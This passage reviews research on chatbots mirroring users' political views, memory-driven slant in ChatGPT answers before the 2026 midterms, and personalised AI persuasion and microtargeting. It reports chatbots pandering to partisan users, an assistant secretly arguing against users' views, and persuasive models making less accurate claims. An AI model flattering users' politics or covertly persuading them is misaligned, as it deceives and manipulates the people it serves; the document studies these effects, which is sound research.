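The agreement rates are hard to trust. When the tone was sympathetic, the populist right-winger declared success in 97% of conversations and the centrist in 76%. But the centrist was instructed to believe that vaccines are broadly safe and that American elections are generally secure, so ChatGPT probably didn't disagree with the centrist more often. The right-winger may simply have declared success more readily. When the tone was confrontational, the same right-winger declared success in only 56% of conversations, which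 is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that pandering is strongest with confrontational users.

A chatbot can also agree with both sides without contradicting itself. For example, a person could believe both that voter ID is a reasonable safeguard, as one conservative character was meant to argue, and that elections are overwhelmingly secure, as a liberal one was. To separate mirroring from ordinary agreement, the researchers would have needed to ask the chatbots about each claim without a partisan user in the conversation.

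The researchers also measured how similar the chatbot's messages were in meaning to the user's. Similarity was typically between 0.70 and 0.79, and it rose by only 0.0016 with each turn, or 0.016 over ten turns. Most of the increase came from conversations with the extreme conservative.

The recommendations are stronger evidence, because they differed for users who made the same request. Of Grok's recommendations for news outlets that the ratings company AllSides places on the left, 81% went to the two liberal characters. For outlets on the right, 95% went to the two conservative ones. Equal treatment would have given each pair 40%. ChatGPT also recommended different sources to the two sides, though it offered liberal and centrist outlets more widely.

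Stereotypes seem to have influenced suggestions that had nothing to do with politics. The most liberal of the five characters received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations of health-food restaurants. The most conservative received 66% of its recommendations of George Orwell's books.

At the end of each session, the researchers asked the same factual questions. When they asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT clearly said no to the extreme conservative about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with more than 85% for centrists and liberals. Many of the other answers were hedged rather than false. Some, for example, acknowledged people's concerns before noting that investigations had found no evidence. When asked similarly open-ended questions about the cause of global warming and the safety of vaccines, ChatGPT gave everyone essentially the same answers. In these answers,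 the difference between users was mainly in how firmly ChatGPT stated the facts.

### How implicit the signal was

The characters didn't name their ideology, but a chatbot could infer which side they were on using only ordinary stance detection. They were instructed to argue for a list of opinions and to persuade the chatbot. The right-wing activist had to argue that elites are deliberately weakening national identity, and the mainstream liberal had to argue that many election laws amount to voter suppression.

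GPT-4o could usually tell the liberal characters from the conservative ones by their opening messages alone, though it sometimes mistook the populist right-winger's attacks on elites for far-left ones. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that real users express their politics less clearly and consistently, and describe their estimates as an upper limit on the effect in ordinary use.

The experiment therefore shows how chatbots treat people who argue with them about politics, but not how they treat someone who asks about a Senate race after asking for help with a spreadsheet and a cover letter.

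### Partisan vocabulary in real chats

In the supplement to their paper, Bisbee and colleagues looked for mirroring in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They compiled 60 pairs of terms, such as "estate tax" and "death tax", and scored the user's and the chatbot's vocabulary in each conversation from −1 (all liberal terms) to 1 (all conservative terms). They left out conversations in which the user asked for a particular political perspective.

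Across 7,674 conversations, the chatbot's score rose by 0.32 for each one-point increase in the user's score. Suppose a user writes "illegal immigrant" three times and "undocumented worker" once. If the score is the difference between the two counts divided by their total, the user's score is (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, and we would expect the chatbot's score to be 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16 higher than if the user had used both terms equally often.

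Repeating a user's words is a very mild form of mirroring, and sometimes it is part of the task. Anyone who summarises an article about the "death tax" will probably use the phrase. The chatbot's vocabulary may also reveal little about the person. When Bisbee and colleagues compared different conversations by the same user, the relationship was stronger, at 0.42. Many of these users had switched from one side's terms to the other's between chats. A chatbot that followed such switches was responding to the words in each chat, since it could hardly have inferred a new ideology each time.

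### ChatGPT users before the midterms

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from a Princeton University Center for Information Technology Policy study of real users and their histories. The researchers recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants reported their party, ideology and voting intentions to the researchers, who didn't pass this information to ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts between October 31 and November 3, 2026.

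The questions were about the Senate candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether ChatGPT had used its memory.

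The audit had to ask twice in each setting because ChatGPT words its answer differently every time. For example, if two answers without memory differed in slant by 0.50 standard deviations on average by chance, and an answer with memory differed from one without by 0.62, memory would account for only the extra 0.12. The audit found an extra difference of that size, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This figure includes changes in either direction.

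The answers shifted towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. This is equivalent to about one answer in twelve moving a full point towards that party. The shift was statistically significant at the 5% level, but if it only just reached that level, the true shift could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.20 standard deviations.

When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote; the judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers. CITP found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the analysis, in which answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

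CITP notes that even with memory off, a model can often access the user's full name and approximate location. The audit therefore measures what ChatGPT's memory adds, since any mirroring based on a name or location would appear in answers both with and without memory.

An explicit memory of the user's politics can have a clearer effect on which sources a model cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* gave six models one-line memories and had them answer questions about the same midterms from a fixed set of search results, in 3,000 trials. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the models' citations to the right, as did a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media. The memory about distrust also raised the citation of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. The largest effect came from memories that named a publisher the user liked, which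 made that publisher appear among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often.

### Why the effect was smaller in the field

We can roughly compare some of these results by dividing the gap between the answers given to the two sides by the length of the scale. A five-point scale is four points long, and the Princeton scale is six points long. For CITP, the table assumes that the answers given to Democrats and to Republicans each moved 0.08 points towards the user's own side.

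| Study | What the model received | Gap between the sides | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, open-weight models | A biography stating the user's ideology | 0.83 to 1.48 points | 21% to 37% |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, closed models | A biography stating the user's ideology | 0.61 to 0.68 points | 15% to 17% |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, all models | One side's terms in the question | 0.74 points | 19% |
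| Bisbee and colleagues, real chats | Only one side's terms from the user | 0.64 points | 32% |
| CITP | The user's own ChatGPT history | about 0.17 points | about 3% |

The scales measure different things, so only the large differences mean much. The gap in the Princeton audit was about a fifth as large as the smallest gap with stated biographies.

Weak signals in people's histories could explain the whole difference. For GPT-6 Luna, the gap between liberal and conservative biographies was 17% of the scale. If one participant in six had a history that revealed their politics as clearly as a biography, and the other histories revealed nothing, the average gap would be about 3%. This is plausible because most people discuss politics with an assistant only occasionally. However, CITP hasn't published how the shift varied with what participants had told ChatGPT. If the effect is concentrated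 in a few people, those who discuss politics with ChatGPT every day may get noticeably slanted answers.

The questions also differed. POLI-SHIFT and the questionnaire study required a model to take a position, often by choosing from a list. Most of the Princeton questions were requests for information about candidates and policies, which give a model less opportunity to agree with the user. When people asked ChatGPT whom to vote for, it could describe the candidates without recommending one.

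Real users also have more mixed opinions than simulated ones. If ChatGPT had stored Ruth's views on Medicare and on guns, its answers might have moved left on one question and right on another. These shifts would not show up in an average shift towards her party, though they could add to the extra difference of 0.12 that CITP found in either direction. The student study by Jain and colleagues suggests another reason for small averages, since explanations moved closer to a student's views mainly when the model had inferred those views correctly.

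### Models that agree more with the left

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) found that models were not equally agreeable to left-wing and right-wing users, a difference that mirroring alone would not explain. The study had four open models from the Qwen and Llama families respond to arguments over up to five turns and measured how often the model accepted the user's argument.

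In tests using arguments from 5,376 real debates on Debate.org, the models accepted 39.0% of left-wing users' arguments, 15.5% of right-wing users' and 3.3% of radical right users'. The gap between left and right was 7.6 percentage points after adjusting for differences such as how knowledgeable the users seemed. When the model read both sides of the same debate, it preferred the left-wing debater in 61% of cases and the right-wing debater in 33%. Merely agreeing with whoever was speaking would not have produced this pattern.

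Left-wing users usually defend left-wing positions, which the models may have favoured regardless of who defended them. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore generated new debates in which users of every orientation defended both sides. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it gives the state too much power. With the position held fixed, the models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument. When the position was conservative, they accepted 37.0% of arguments from left-wing users and 10.8% of those from radical right users.

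But the users' arguments still differed, and a model that gives more weight to harm to workers than to state overreach would produce this gap even if it inferred nothing about the user. To isolate the effect of the user's identity, the researchers would have to assign the same argument, word for word, to users with different political profiles.

These findings are compatible with mirroring, because a model can move towards a user and still disagree. Suppose a model starts at −1 on a scale from −3 (left) to 3 (right). With a right-wing user at 2, it moves one point to 0, leaving a gap of 2. With a left-wing user at −2, it moves only to −1.2, leaving a gap of 0.8. The model moves five times as far for the right-wing user but is still closer to the left-wing one. The debates followed a similar pattern. In conversations with simulated users who chose their own positions, acceptance of radical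 right arguments rose from 8.8% on the first turn to 18.6% on the fifth, while acceptance of left-wing arguments rose from 48.2% to 81.9%.

The preference for left-wing users also depends on a model's training data. Elbouanani and colleagues trained two Qwen models further on matching articles from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, xAI's rival encyclopedia. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one, but after training on Grokipedia it was 1.2 points less likely. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 points after training on Grokipedia.

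## Choosing arguments to fit a person's views

An assistant that infers its users' views can mirror them. A campaign or a developer could use the same inferences to move users towards its own view instead. Suppose a campaign wants Ruth, the Democrat who opposes new restrictions on guns, to support background checks for gun buyers.

A model of Ruth's politics could help a campaign choose what to talk to her about. A candidate who disagrees with her about guns can talk about Medicare instead.

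It could also help the campaign appeal to values she already holds. Psychologists call this moral reframing, a technique that Feinberg and Willer reviewed in 2019. Supporters of gun laws usually talk about preventing harm, but if Ruth cares most about personal freedom, the campaign could instead argue that background checks stop criminals and leave law-abiding owners free to buy what they like.

Finally, the campaign could answer the reasons Ruth gives for her view. If she has written that background checks would lead to a national register of gun owners, the campaign could reply that federal law forbids one. Costello, Pennycook and Rand used this approach in 2024, when they had a language model rebut the evidence each person gave for believing a conspiracy theory.

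Her party might be enough to suggest an issue, but only her own words would reveal her worry about a register.

### What accuracy is worth

Suppose an audience consists of two groups, and a campaign has one argument suited to each. On average, each argument moves people in the group it suits by m points and people in the other group by n points. The larger group makes up a share p of the audience. A program guesses each person's group correctly with probability q.

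If the campaign sends everyone the argument that suits the larger group, the average shift is pm + (1 − p)n. If it follows the program's guesses, the average shift is qm + (1 − q)n. Subtracting one from the other gives

gain from following the guesses = (q − p)(m − n)

| p | q | m | n | One argument for everyone | Following the guesses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
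| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 4.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | −1 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

With equal groups and 80% accuracy, the campaign gains 0.6 points. Even perfect accuracy would gain only 1 point, because a mismatched argument already has most of the effect of a matched one. Accuracy matters much more when a mismatched argument backfires, as in the last row.

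In the third row, the program does harm because it is right less often than someone who always guesses the larger group. The campaign can avoid this loss by combining each guess with the base rate, the share of people in each group. If the program is equally accurate for both groups, the chance that someone it assigns to the smaller group really belongs there is

(0.65 × 0.3) ÷ (0.65 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.7) ≈ 0.44

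Since this is below one half, the campaign should send that person the larger group's argument anyway, which makes the gain zero instead of negative.

A program can still be useful if its predictions are more certain for some people than for others. Suppose it gives a tenth of the audience an 80% chance of belonging to the smaller group. Switching arguments for those people gains (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2 points each, or 0.12 points across the whole audience.

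The formula leaves out the option of giving everyone the same argument. If that argument moves everyone by more than m, it persuades better than tailoring, even when every guess about people's views is right.

### Choosing among tested advertisements

Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to choose political messages for them. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured its value in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). MIT News described the study in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

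In 2022 the researchers randomly assigned more than 23,000 people to see either a video advertisement or only basic information about a policy. Some advertisements were about the US Citizenship Act, an immigration bill, and others were about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers used the results to train a program to predict which advertisement would persuade each viewer most. They then tested the program on more than 5,000 people, each of whom saw the advertisement it chose for them, one chosen at random, the one that had worked best overall, or only the basic information.

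Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. In the formula, with equal groups and a known trait, a 70% advantage requires a mismatched argument to be only about 18% as effective as a matched one. The appeal of most arguments probably doesn't differ that much between groups.

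The advantage of targeting varied between issues. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that even random advertisements changed opinions on basic income, whereas opinions on the immigration bill changed clearly only with targeting. The advantage was smaller in Tappin and colleagues' second experiment, in which the program chose which issue to raise with each person.

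### Messages written for one reader

A language model can write a new message for each person, but it has to guess what will appeal to them. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested such messages on 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten attributes, including their age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words. Depending on the condition, its instructions included between one and nine of the reader's attributes, the same number of wrong attributes, or none.

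The table gives the average shift in percentage points compared with people who read no message.

| Issue | Correct attributes | Wrong attributes | No attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

Based on the averages, m in the formula is roughly 4.83 and n is roughly 3.12. The difference of 1.71 points was not statistically significant. The difference between correctly tailored and untailored messages was not significant either, but its P-value of 0.226 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to 0.8 points. An advantage of more than 1 point from correct tailoring is therefore unlikely for this model and prompt.

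On NATO, GPT-4 persuaded readers much better when it was given their correct attributes than when it was given wrong ones, but it persuaded them best when it was given none. Each additional attribute raised the effect by only 0.13 points on average, which was not significant either.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments for these positions may appeal to nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have had an inaccurate picture of what particular groups believe. Or it may have captured a group's average opinion but applied it to every member, producing stereotyped messages. Hackenburg and Margetts later agreed with critics, in the letter *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), that other models or methods might still show an advantage.

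Argyle, Busby and colleagues found a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). Most of their messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither customised messages nor interactive conversations clearly outperformed a single generic message.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky did find a small advantage from matching political advertisements to people's personalities. They estimated that a better match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, but they counted anyone who rated the advertisement as persuasive as persuaded. People may rate an advertisement highly without changing their minds, so this result doesn't contradict the null results on opinions.

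### Conversations

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a proposition online for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. The researchers assigned each person a side. In half of the conditions, they gave the opponent the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They measured whether people moved towards their opponent's side.

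With this personal information, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent of producing greater agreement. This is equivalent to being more persuasive in 64.4% of comparisons, excluding ties. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

The 64.4% figure compares a personalised model with a person, so it does not measure the value of personalisation. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found an error in the calculation. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with personalisation, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. By the same conversion, the personalised version would be more persuasive in about 60% of the comparisons where the two versions differed.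 The experiment is too small to distinguish a large advantage from none.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to measure a small effect. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, read a written message, or were in a control group. The conversations covered 707 political issues and averaged seven turns. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after.

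The researchers tested three kinds of personalisation. First, they included the person's initial rating and written explanation of it in the model's instructions. Second, they trained models on conversations that came with this information and with demographic and political details. Third, they used the same information in a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be, to choose among several possible replies.

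| Change to the model or its instructions | Additional shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Adding personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a reward model with open models | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Personalisation had a real but small effect, moving opinions by an extra 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). That is about 5% of the 9.4 points by which the average condition moved opinions. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

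Moral reframing did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But the models had no information about participants' moral values, so they had to guess which values to appeal to. The technique might work better when the model has that information.

Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

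Chen, Kalla and Le looked for tailoring in conversations with more recent models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). People's opinions changed slightly more when a model tailored its messages or asked them personal questions. But the researchers did not assign these strategies at random, and a model may tailor more when the person is already receptive. Opinion change was more than four times as strongly associated with calls to action as with tailoring, perhaps because models urge people to act once they have begun to agree.

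### Why the results differ

The three teams made different comparisons, which helps reconcile their results. Tappin and colleagues found a 70% advantage over the best single advertisement, but advertisements typically move opinions only slightly. Salvi and colleagues' 81.2% figure is relative to human debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the same models with and without personal information, which is the most relevant comparison here, and their estimate is the most precise.

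How each team matched arguments to people also matters. Tappin and colleagues had measured how thousands of viewers responded to each advertisement, so their program could find differences nobody would have predicted. GPT-4 had to rely on general assumptions about what a Republican or a woman in her sixties might find convincing. Tappin and colleagues' program also chose among existing videos, some of which may have worked badly on particular groups. A capable language model may write arguments that work reasonably well on everyone, which leaves less for targeting to improve.

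A chatbot that starts with no information about a person can still tailor its arguments during the conversation. If it argues for background checks and Ruth replies that she fears a register, it can address that fear. Having personal information in advance then gives the model a head start of only a message or two. This probably helps explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small effect, even though one of their methods gave the model people's own explanations.

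### Answering a person's own reasons

The conspiracy experiments follow this pattern. In the original study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. According to a review that Velez and colleagues cite, AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. But Costello and colleagues compared their dialogues with conversations about unrelated subjects, so their result shows that the dialogues worked but not how much of the effect came from answering each person's own evidence.

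*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) tests whether a factual argument changes a person's attitude more when it targets a belief they describe as central to their position. Participants answered a language model's questions about an issue they cared deeply about, and the model identified that central belief. They then received an argument against it, an argument against another relevant belief they had not mentioned, or a placebo. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the effects were still present a week later. The argument against the central belief changed people's overall attitude more and for longer.

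This is better evidence for fitting arguments to people than most microtargeting studies provide. If Ruth mainly worries about a gun register, an argument about hunting might correct one of her beliefs about hunting without changing her opposition to background checks.

A model can also persuade people with very little information about them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gave GPT-4.1 only a person's answer to a question about economic policy, such as whether rent control is beneficial, and told it to argue for the view most economists hold. After three rounds of conversation, agreement with the misconception the model argued against fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale among people who had received no message about the model's bias.

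### From inferred views to persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, people reported their views or attributes in a survey, or explained their reasons to the model directly. A system that infers views from someone's writing would sometimes be wrong, which would reduce any advantage from tailoring.

The formula gives a rough idea of the loss. A perfect guess gains (1 − p)(m − n), so the share of that gain that remains with accuracy q is

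(q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

GPT-4o inferred party among active Reddit partisans with an accuracy of about 0.8. For equal groups, that accuracy gives a share of 60%. If the 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured depended entirely on a trait like this, inferring the trait at that accuracy would reduce the gain to about 0.26 points. The first section estimated an accuracy of 0.62 for guessing a policy view from a citizen's exact ideology, which would reduce the gain to about 0.10 points. Some of the original 0.43 may have come from people's written explanations, which a program can't recover from their party.

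*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of the whole chain, an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. A trained program used each person's profile to predict which news sources and style of argument they would prefer. GPT-4o mini then searched a collection of more than 70,000 articles and wrote a reply in the predicted style about whether a political statement was true.

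Proma and colleagues tested a bot that tailored its replies to people's demographics and personality, not their writing. People who saw one of its replies and two from other participants moved 0.35 points closer to the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 points for those who saw three replies from other participants. The study didn't include an untailored bot, so the difference may come entirely from the bot having accurate information.

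| Study | Information about the person | Where it came from | Advantage over an untailored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | One to four characteristics | Survey | Up to 70% larger shift |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine attributes | Survey | −1.37 points, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six attributes | Survey | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitudes, reasons and demographics | Survey | 0.43 points |
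| Proma and colleagues | Preferred news sources and style | Predicted from a profile | Not tested |

It is hard to find published tests that infer people's political views from their ordinary writing, tailor an argument to those views and compare it with an untailored argument. Such a test would also need an argument tailored to people's self-reported views. Comparing the two tailored arguments would show how much errors in the inferred views reduce persuasion.

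In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people got relationship advice for five days from a chatbot that had a survey-based profile of them, summaries of their earlier conversations, or neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was changed mainly with repeated use, not with personalisation. The type of personalisation did affect how receptive they were to advice and how much they disclosed. More disclosure would give a persuasive chatbot more information for choosing its arguments, though the study did not test political persuasion.

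### Tracking beliefs during a conversation

A persuader could also revise its estimate of a person's views after every message. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a simulated listener that updates its beliefs after each message.

The researchers first studied how real people change their minds. GPT-5 tried to persuade participants, who rated their agreement with a proposition after each of its messages. The researchers then grouped 84 of these conversations by how the ratings changed. In 44 of them, the participant's rating barely changed. In the other 40, it changed substantially early on and then partly reverted.

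The simulated listener holds its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change to one alters the probability of others. At each turn it goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims. It notes which beliefs each claim concerns, which way it pushes, and how much it appeals to logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs. Claims have more effect if they are more relevant or use a style to which this listener is susceptible.
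3. A language model writes the listener's reply from the updated beliefs.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how an argument about one belief changes another. Suppose a listener gives a 40% chance that short videos reduce attention spans. If they do, the listener thinks there is a 70% chance that social media make people stupid, and if they don't, a 30% chance. The overall chance is

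0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

A claim about attention spans then doubles the odds of the first belief, from 2 to 3 up to 4 to 3, which raises its probability to 0.57. The chance that social media make people stupid rises to

0.57 × 0.7 + 0.43 × 0.3 ≈ 0.53

If the link between the two beliefs were weaker, with chances of 49% and 44% instead of 70% and 30%, the same claim would raise the overall chance only from 46% to 47%. A persuader with an accurate network could therefore look for the belief on which the person's position depends most, much as researchers did by asking participants in the experiment on central beliefs.

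GPT-5.4 rated how human the listeners seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The Bayesian listener scored 81, real people scored 80, and a plain language model told to play a listener scored 65. These ratings are another model's judgment, and sounding human doesn't mean that the network predicts what a particular person believes. Moore and colleagues built the networks for 27 prepared propositions and did not use them to choose arguments for real people. To choose arguments for Ruth this way, a persuader would have to infer her beliefs and the links between them from her writing, and could make any of the errors of stance detection.

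Developers could still use better simulated listeners to train persuasive models, because they could test arguments without recruiting people. When the persuader was deliberately naive, the plain language model moved toward the persuader's position, while the Bayesian listener moved slightly away from it. A developer who trained a persuader on the plain model might therefore reward arguments that do not work on people.

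### Persuasion in ordinary use

In almost all of these experiments, researchers chose a subject and paid people to discuss it. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people use it for four weeks, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the assistant secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

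The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the secret persuasion would have changed 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the secret persuasion group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received at least one persuasive conversation because of their assignment. A passing mention of basic income in a conversation about something else is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation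 about it. The delay before the final survey may also have mattered, since the effect was larger among people whose conversations had given the assistant an opening to raise the subject in the previous 24 hours.

No group received untailored secret arguments, so the experiment didn't measure how much tailoring adds. The results do suggest that it adds very little in ordinary use. If tailoring increased a shift of 0.034 standard deviations by a fifth, it would add about 0.007. The assistant also got each person's position from a survey and didn't have to infer it.

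More capable models could raise these figures. In a separate survey experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The gain from tailoring would double if better models doubled the effects of both matched and mismatched arguments, but it wouldn't change if they added the same number of points to both.

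Suspicion also limits persuasion. The people whose assistant secretly argued with them were more likely to consider it biased and less willing to keep using it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment with 2,144 Americans, warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. These people also wrote more and argued back more.

Telling people a chatbot's purpose can have a similar effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants read before the conversation that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and saw its exact instructions. The conversations covered 60 British policy issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. The disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.2 percentage points on the half of the issues where the researchers expected less persuasion, and by 7.6 points on the other half.

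Warning people that a message is tailored to them may not remove its persuasive advantage. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested a pop-up warning shown with political advertisements matched to people's personality. In three studies, the matched advertisements were more persuasive than unmatched ones despite the warning.
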